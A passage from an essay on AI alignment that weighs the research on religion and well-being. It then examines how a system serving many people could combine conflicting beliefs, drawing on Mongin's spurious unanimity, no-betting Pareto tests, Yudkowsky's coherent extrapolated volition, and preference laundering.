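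Former believers are a poor sample of believers. Some left because they were already unhappy in their church, so they had less to lose. Others had friends outside it who made leaving easier. A system that corrected everyone's beliefs would also change the beliefs of people who would never have left on their own, including those whose whole lives depend on their parish. These people could lose much more than those who chose to leave.

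Many people who leave a religion still believe, so some of what looks like residue is faith they still hold. The John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* describes people who want to believe but feel no connection with God, people who can't live by the rules, and American evangelicals who dropped the label after the 2016 election and may still have believed in God.

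Another difference is that people usually leave a church that carries on without them. If a whole village lost its faith at once, nobody would have to choose between keeping their friends and being honest about their beliefs, but the village might soon lose shared activities such as the choir. Studies of individuals who leave can't show which effect would be larger.

### Do comforting mistakes help?

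Psychologists have also studied false beliefs unrelated to religion. In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people typically think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and expect too much of the future. They thought these "positive illusions" help people be happy, care about others and work productively.

Critics objected that much of the evidence did not include a measure of whether people's beliefs about themselves were true. A woman who says she is a better driver than most may be right, and being good at things can make people happy. Later research has partly addressed this problem, with mixed results. Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, pooled many studies and found that people who overrate themselves tend to feel better. But David de Meza and Chris Dawson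 (2020), in *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be*, used a survey that asked 1,601 British people every year how they expected their finances to change, and then recorded what happened. Over 18 years, the realists had higher well-being than both the optimists and the pessimists.

Someone who is optimistic about money may borrow too much and will eventually be disappointed. The sick woman's hope of a cure carries a similar risk, but her belief that Mary hears her prayers carries much less. The finding about money is therefore a reason to correct beliefs that people will act on and see fail, but it has little bearing on beliefs that nobody can test. Believing in Mary is also very different from having a high opinion of one's driving, so the findings about people who flatter themselves are not much more relevant to her case.

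Placebo research tests what happens when people are told the truth about their pills. In *Placebos without Deception*, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues (2010) divided 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome into two groups. They gave one group pills that they openly described as inert and gave the other group no pills. After three weeks, 59% of those taking the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the rest.

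A larger trial by Anthony Lembo and colleagues (2021), with 262 patients, added a third group, who knew only that their pills might be either peppermint oil or a placebo. On a scale of symptom severity, patients with no pills improved by 52.3 points in six weeks, those with openly inert pills by 90.6, and those with disguised placebos by 100.3. The share of the placebo's benefit that survived disclosure was therefore about

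(90.6 − 52.3) / (100.3 − 52.3) ≈ 0.8

That is a remarkably large remaining benefit for a pill with no active ingredient. But the patients still had some reason to hope, because the researchers had told them that placebos can work even when people know what they are taking. Patients who got no pills may also have been disappointed and rated their symptoms as worse. The ratings measured discomfort, and placebos, open or disguised, do far more for how ill people feel than for tumours or infections.

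An assistant could honestly tell the sick woman that bathing at Lourdes might ease her pain or tiredness for a while, even if the water has no special power. It couldn't promise her four-fifths of the benefit, because nobody has tested holy water on people who were told it was ordinary, and a pilgrim who had hoped to meet Mary might find the idea insulting.

### When the belief does the harm

Some religious beliefs make people feel worse. *The Emotional Toll of Hell* reports two large international studies in which belief in heaven was associated with higher well-being and belief in hell with lower well-being, once the analysis separated the two beliefs. The pattern held in comparisons of countries and of individuals. In a third study, an experiment with Americans, reminders of hell reduced positive emotions and increased negative ones. The experiment is better evidence of causation, but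 it measured a brief change in mood, and some participants may not have believed in hell.

Averages hide this difference. If belief in heaven comforts one woman and belief in hell terrifies another, a survey that combines their answers may show that religion has almost no effect. Fear can also outlast the rest of a person's faith. In *To Hell With the Devil*, Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied negative beliefs that linger among people who have left religion. A man may stop praying and leave his church but still lie awake worrying about hell, in which case he has lost the comforts of religion while most of the fear remains.

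Religious beliefs can also lead to deaths, as when Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions. In *Child Fatalities from Religion-Motivated Medical Neglect*, Seth Asser and Rita Swan (1998) examined the deaths, between 1975 and 1995, of 172 American children whose families had relied on religious healing instead of medicine. They judged that 140 of the children had conditions that more than 90% of patients survive with medical care. The cases leave little doubt that such neglect happens, but they can't show how common it is, because Swan campaigned against it and helped to collect them.

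Surveys about flourishing leave out children who have died. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite research linking religion with lower mortality overall, so such deaths are probably too rare to reverse the average result, but they are still a good reason not to rely on that average. A system can tell a father that his daughter has a treatable infection without first deciding whether religion as a whole does people good.

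### What is left without the belief

The evidence suggests that much of the well-being people get from religion comes from friends and regular gatherings, which can help people whether or not the doctrine is true. A system therefore shouldn't assume that a religious practice is worth nothing to someone who stops believing, or keep only the parts that are easy to copy. If the sick woman has lost her faith, a choir whose members talk in the pub afterwards will probably do more for her than a concert subscription, and her old parish may do more than either if she still feels at home there.

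How well someone does after losing a belief also depends on other people. Suppose a man's friends at church add 20 to his well-being, his hope of heaven adds 10 and his fear of hell subtracts 25, for a total of 5. If he stops believing and keeps his friends, he has 20. If the church tells its members to avoid him, he has 0, and if he also still fears hell, he has −25. An assistant that considered only whether his beliefs were true would treat these outcomes as the same. If he asks whether hell exists, the assistant should still answer honestly, but it could also ask who else he has to talk to.

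None of these studies measures what believers want. The placebo trials come closest to testing what remains when people know the truth, but those patients wanted relief, which a pill can give them whatever it contains. If the pilgrim at the grotto stopped believing but rated her life as highly as before, because she had found a kind congregation and a good choir, the surveys would record no loss, even if she missed Mary more than anything.

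## Combining people whose beliefs conflict

Most of the examples so far involve an assistant that serves one person. A system that acts for a town, or for all of humanity, has to combine the preferences of people whose beliefs conflict, and false beliefs can then cause a kind of harm that they can't cause when a system serves only one person.

The two pilgrims who could only travel to Lourdes together both wrongly believed that the water would cure them. An assistant could object to their trip only if it knew, or thought it knew, that they were wrong. When people's beliefs conflict, however, they may all agree to a plan that will leave them worse off as a group, whoever is right.

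### A wager on a prophecy

Suppose that two communities share an AI system that manages their grain. A prophet announces that a dry spring will flow again by midsummer. Community A gives the prophecy a probability of 0.9, and community B gives it 0.1. They propose a wager in which the loser pays the winner 10 tonnes of grain, and each side also burns 2 tonnes at a ceremony to seal the bet. Each community thinks it has a 0.9 chance of winning, so each expects to gain

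0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 2 = 6

Both ask the system to go ahead. But the 10 tonnes only move from one community to the other, while 4 tonnes are lost. If the true probability is p, A's expected gain is 20p − 12 tonnes and B's is 8 − 20p, which add up to −4 whatever p is.

If the sick woman is right about the water, a system that honours her preference to go to Lourdes as it stands serves her well. The two communities, by contrast, will have no more grain between them whatever happens to the spring.

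### Spurious unanimity

According to the Pareto principle, which economists often use, society should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. The wager is a case of spurious unanimity, in which people agree on an option only because they hold conflicting beliefs about its results. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreement gives society no reason to act.

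In Mongin's main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that a way of life they consider backward will disappear. The other group loves that way of life and expects only a little extra convenience. They can't both be right about what the bridge will do. Mongin thinks that a preference isn't a reason in itself, and the two groups' reasons for their preferences conflict. An organisation considering paying for the bridge therefore can't rely on the fact that everyone wants it, though the bridge may still be a good idea.

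Suppose that each member of a group maximises expected value, using their own probabilities and values, and that a system acting for the group must do the same. In 1995 Mongin proved that, under some technical conditions, such a system can respect every unanimous preference only by copying one member's probabilities or one member's values. Under a stronger version of the Pareto principle, even that is impossible. In the wager, a system that gave the communities equal weight might average their probabilities and get 0.5. At that probability the plan has an expected loss of 2 for each community, so the system would have to reject a plan that both prefer. The problem remains when people can't give exact probabilities, as most people couldn't for the existence of God. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces similar impossibility results for people with imprecise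 beliefs to spurious unanimity too.

Mongin would also dismiss some agreements in which nobody is mistaken. In a second version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. The "cynics" want only the first effect and the "sentimentalists" want only the second, but both groups want the bridge on balance. Rejecting this agreement seems too strict, because both groups will get what they expect. If Catholics want a town to repair its old church for Mass, and atheists want it repaired for concerts, a system doesn't need them to agree on why, even if each group would prefer that the other not use the church.

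### Three repairs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, apply the Pareto principle only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. They imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so each must be more than five-sixths sure that he will win. The restricted principle doesn't apply to the duel or to the wager. But Gilboa and colleagues prove that it still determines how a group's view must depend on its members' views. The group's values must be a weighted sum of theirs, and so must its probabilities:

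group's probability = w × A's probability + (1 − w) × B's probability

A further condition rules out negative weights. The group's probability for the prophecy then lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and a system that counts everyone's grain equally will refuse the wager.

This formula doesn't use the AI's own beliefs. If both communities gave the prophecy a probability of 0.9, the group's probability would also be 0.9, even if the AI had surveyed the rock and found no water.

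Combining probabilities can also lose information that people have. Mongin imagines an urn in which a few of the balls, say 5%, are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer then asks whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even, meaning zero or two. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other person has too, so she says no. If both say no, both must have drawn white balls, and the observer can be certain that the total is two, which no average of their opinions would show. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to the 2004 proposal, which can require a choice that everyone would reject if they pooled their private information.

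A system that can talk to people should therefore ask for their reasons before it combines their probabilities. A's elders may remember that the spring comes back every forty years, and B's engineers may know that a new well has drained it.

The second repair adds a test to the Pareto principle. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) requires that everyone involved prefer the plan and that there be some single probability at which they would all gain. A gains from the wager only if p is above 0.6, and B gains only if it is below 0.4, so the wager fails. Many other deals pass even though people disagree about the probabilities. For example, Agnes gives her start-up a 0.9 chance of making $10 million, but she won't risk $1 million of her own money on it. Barry gives it only a 0.3 chance, but he will put up the money in return for half the profit, since he expects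 to make 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. Both would gain from the deal at either probability, so it passes.

An AI could apply this test without taking a view on the prophecy, or even knowing what the communities believe. But Gilboa and colleagues designed it for questions like next year's oil price, where they know of no objective way to measure the probability. They write that if probabilities were purely objective, they would recommend finding and using the true one. So a system with a good survey of the rock has no reason to rely on this test alone.

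The test also has a weakness that matters for religion, because it allows probabilities that nobody holds. Gilboa and colleagues point out that someone could add a possibility in which the plan brings everyone eternal bliss. Even if nobody believed in it, everyone would gain under a probability that gave it enough weight, so a plan that was only a bet would pass.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) avoids this by considering only people's actual beliefs and mixtures of them. Its "belief-neutral" criterion rejects a plan if it does worse under every one of these. The paper illustrates this with a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who argued about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe thought the probability was 0.9 and Bob thought it was 0.1. They agreed to bet $100, but they would have to cut the pillow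 open to settle the bet, and the winner would have to spend $50 on a new one. Each expected to make $35, but together they were certain to lose $50. They may have thought the fun was worth it, which a planner could find out by asking them. The wager on the spring fails in the same way, because the communities lose 4 tonnes at every probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

To use this criterion, an AI has to be sure that somebody is mistaken, but it doesn't have to know who. The criterion often doesn't settle what to do. Suppose Bob had thought the pillow was probably poisonous, and that getting rid of a poisonous pillow would do a lot of good. The bet would then be worthwhile according to Bob's beliefs and wasteful according to Joe's. Many religious disputes are like this. If one community thinks a festival will prevent a plague and another thinks it is a waste of food, a system can't choose for both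 without considering who is right.

The criterion is more useful when people agree on an overall figure. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss motorists who know how common accidents are but expect them to happen to other people. Similarly, five villages might agree that only one of them will get rain this year, but each trusts a prophet who has promised it the rain, so none wants to store grain. A system can know that four of the villages will need stored grain without deciding which prophet is right.

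None of these repairs helps if everyone makes the same mistake. If both communities gave the prophecy a probability of 0.9, and planted crops that need a lot of water because of it, the plan would pass all three tests. Welfare economists of the "ex post" school think the observer should use people's own values but supply the probabilities itself. That would prevent the bad harvest, but Mongin complains that the school offers little guidance on how to choose the probabilities.

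An AI with better evidence should usually show it to both communities first, since this may end the disagreement. If it doesn't, the system can reasonably rely on its survey when deciding how much shared grain to plant. But it has no such evidence about whether God will send rain to the faithful, and for questions like that the belief-neutral criterion is safer. It lets a system refuse plans that turn out worse whichever community's beliefs are used to judge them, without claiming to know whose religion is true.

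### Easier to block than to create

CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal to act on humanity's shared extrapolated wishes, would deal with the wager by extrapolating each person's wishes before combining them. Both extrapolated communities would have all the AI's information about the spring, so they would probably no longer both want to bet. They could still disagree about values, and about anything else that more knowledge wouldn't settle.

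Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, without strong opposition. This isn't a majority vote, and he suggests that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%. If the system simply added up strength of feeling, the 10% would win whenever each of them cared more than six times as much as each person in the 60%. He also thinks it should be "easier to counter coherence than to create coherence". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives two easy cases. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone would want to avoid that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone, since people would go on disagreeing about them.

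Under this rule, no religion could use the AI to convert the world against strong opposition, and a secular majority couldn't use it to abolish prayer. But making plans easy to block favours the status quo. Yudkowsky, for example, would like people to stop ageing. Suppose that, even after extrapolation, 10% of people felt very strongly that God means everyone to grow old and die. They could reasonably refuse treatment for themselves, but it is hard to see why they should be able to refuse it for everyone else. A good rule would make it easy for people to block interference in their own lives without making it easy to block how others choose to live.

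Yudkowsky left the rule out of CEV's starting procedure. He worried that if every large change needed wide agreement, ending the need for compromise would itself require compromise, and people would be stuck with the programmers' first attempt.

People's agreement to run CEV may also be spurious. The al-Qaeda programmers accept it because they expect Islam to win, and atheists could accept it because they expect Islam to lose. Whether CEV is still a good bargain depends on what would happen without it. Suppose two groups each value their own view's victory at 10 and the other's at −10, and each is 90% sure that extrapolation would favour its own view. Each then expects 8 from CEV. If they would otherwise leave each other alone, which is worth 0 to both, no single probability makes CEV better for both groups, so their agreement fails the no-betting test. Now suppose they would otherwise fight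 over the AI, with each side equally likely to win and the fighting itself doing 2 units of harm to each. Fighting is then worth −2 to each group, while CEV is worth 0 at a shared probability of 0.5, so the agreement passes. Preventing such a fight is one of Yudkowsky's stated aims.

### Would believers and unbelievers converge?

CEV can do little unless people's wishes agree, so it matters whether religious and secular people would come to agree after long reflection. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities, update them correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities, then those current probabilities must be equal. But a Catholic and an atheist may start with very different probabilities, so the theorem may not apply to them.

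Strong evidence can make those differences unimportant. Suppose A and B learn something that is 100 times more likely if the prophecy is false than if it is true. A's odds on the prophecy fall from 9:1 to 9:100, a probability of about 0.08, and B's probability falls to about 0.001. They still disagree, but both now think the prophecy is probably false. Evidence that is equally likely either way would not change either person's probability, and much of what people could learn about whether Mary hears prayers may be like that.

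They would also have to agree about values. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would both reach the right moral views and be motivated to act on them, even in good conditions. People with different values may agree today because health and money are useful for almost any purpose. For example, a monk and a hedonist both want good hospitals, but they would spend a thousand healthy years very differently.

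A defender of convergence can reply that many apparent conflicts of value come from disagreements about facts. Someone who wants to ban heresy because they believe it sends people to hell wants to save others from torment, and nearly everyone shares that wish. This reply works for heresy laws but not for the monk, who may want to spend his life in contemplation whatever the facts are. The religious residue in former believers is weak evidence against convergence, but these people have had only ordinary lifetimes to reflect, so we can't tell whether the residue would disappear with more reflection.

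MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade between people who still disagree. If one group cares mostly about Jerusalem and another mostly about distant galaxies, both can have nearly everything they want. But trade is much less attractive when one group wants another to suffer.

### Wanting unbelievers punished

Suppose 99 villagers each want to see the village's only atheist flogged, and each values it at 1. She values not being flogged at 50. A system that adds up their preferences favors flogging her, 99 to 50.

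Harsanyi would give the villagers' wish no weight. He thinks utilitarianism is founded on goodwill towards other people, so it can't oblige us to help someone hurt others out of malice. The villagers remain members of the moral community, and he would exclude only their hostile wishes.

This works better for sadism than for religious persecution. An inquisitor may want to punish a heretic out of goodwill, because he believes it will save her from hell. If that belief is false, a system that corrects it first can ignore the preference as misinformed. A system that honours preferences as they stand needs another reason to refuse him. It could ignore all preferences about other people's lives, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested, but then it would also ignore a mother's wish for her son to recover.

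In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin distinguishes filtering the results of a collective decision from filtering the preferences that go into it. Rights filter results, so the villagers' wish could count but nobody could act on it. Laundering removes the wish before preferences are combined. The difference matters when no right is at stake. Suppose a town has two equally good sites for a rubbish tip, and most people prefer the one next to the mosque because they dislike Muslims. Laundering would protect the mosque by excluding that preference, whereas a right not to be attacked wouldn't help. Goodin argues that laundering can respect people's own wishes, since we would rather not have some of our desires and would be ashamed to defend others in public. This argument is less convincing when applied to someone who is proud of his hatred.

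Arbital describes another filter, for use if most people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. The people who contributed to the AI project would get a yes-or-no vote on the result for humanity, based on their extrapolated wishes. If the vote was no, the system would try again without the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare. People who think it is fine to ignore others in this way would have little basis for objecting. But the filter might miss the inquisitor, because he cares about the heretic's welfare.

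### Holding everyone else to ransom

A system could let people bargain instead of adding up their wishes. Nick Bostrom proposed that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament where delegates for each theory negotiate. Arbital considers using a similar parliament for people in CEV. In that parliament, a few vegans could use most of their influence to protect animals, and would probably succeed, because hardly anyone else would care as much about harming animals.

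Negotiators also need to know what will happen if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, each has a chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who really wants others to suffer. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. For the other 99%, a good future is worth 1 and hell is worth −100. If talks fail, they can expect

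0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty universe, worth 0, would be slightly better. So the 1% could demand that the AI use everything as they wish, in return for not creating hell. Even a group a tenth of that size could take about a tenth of the future's value, because if talks failed, the future would be worth only about 0.9 to the others.

In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted that this is more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who might overlook the problem, potentially including himself, is "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV".

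Correcting false beliefs would change the preferences of people who want others in hell only because they think God has condemned them, but not those of people who simply hate unbelievers. A safer starting point for negotiation is one in which nobody can harm anyone else if talks fail. But people would first have to agree on what counts as harm, and someone who thinks blasphemy harms him will want to count more things as harm than an atheist will.

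### Negotiated norms

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, 2024) suggests that instead of adding people's preferences together, an AI system should follow norms that suit its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. We already expect something like this from librarians, who serve Catholics, Muslims and atheists without first combining their preferences. An assistant's norms might include answering factual questions honestly, explaining every religion fairly, and refusing to help anyone punish people for what they believe.

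People can accept the same norm for different reasons. A Muslim might oppose punishing unbelief because the Qur'an says that there is no compulsion in religion, and an atheist might oppose it because she wants to be left alone. Both expect the norm to have the same result, and both would benefit from it whether or not God exists, so their agreement differs from the wager. Mongin also separates what people prefer from what they decide together. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democracy, but not one that calls democracy into question.

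Negotiation favours the powerful and leaves out young children and people not yet born. Giving everyone equal weight would be fairer, but a commenter on Arbital's page objects that it would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation the project would need.

Negotiators can also agree on a norm only because their beliefs conflict. Two religions might both accept that an assistant should promote whichever has more followers in 2070, because each expects to be larger. If they shared a forecast, at least one of them would have no reason to agree. They would do better to look for rules that each could accept even if it turned out to be the smaller religion.
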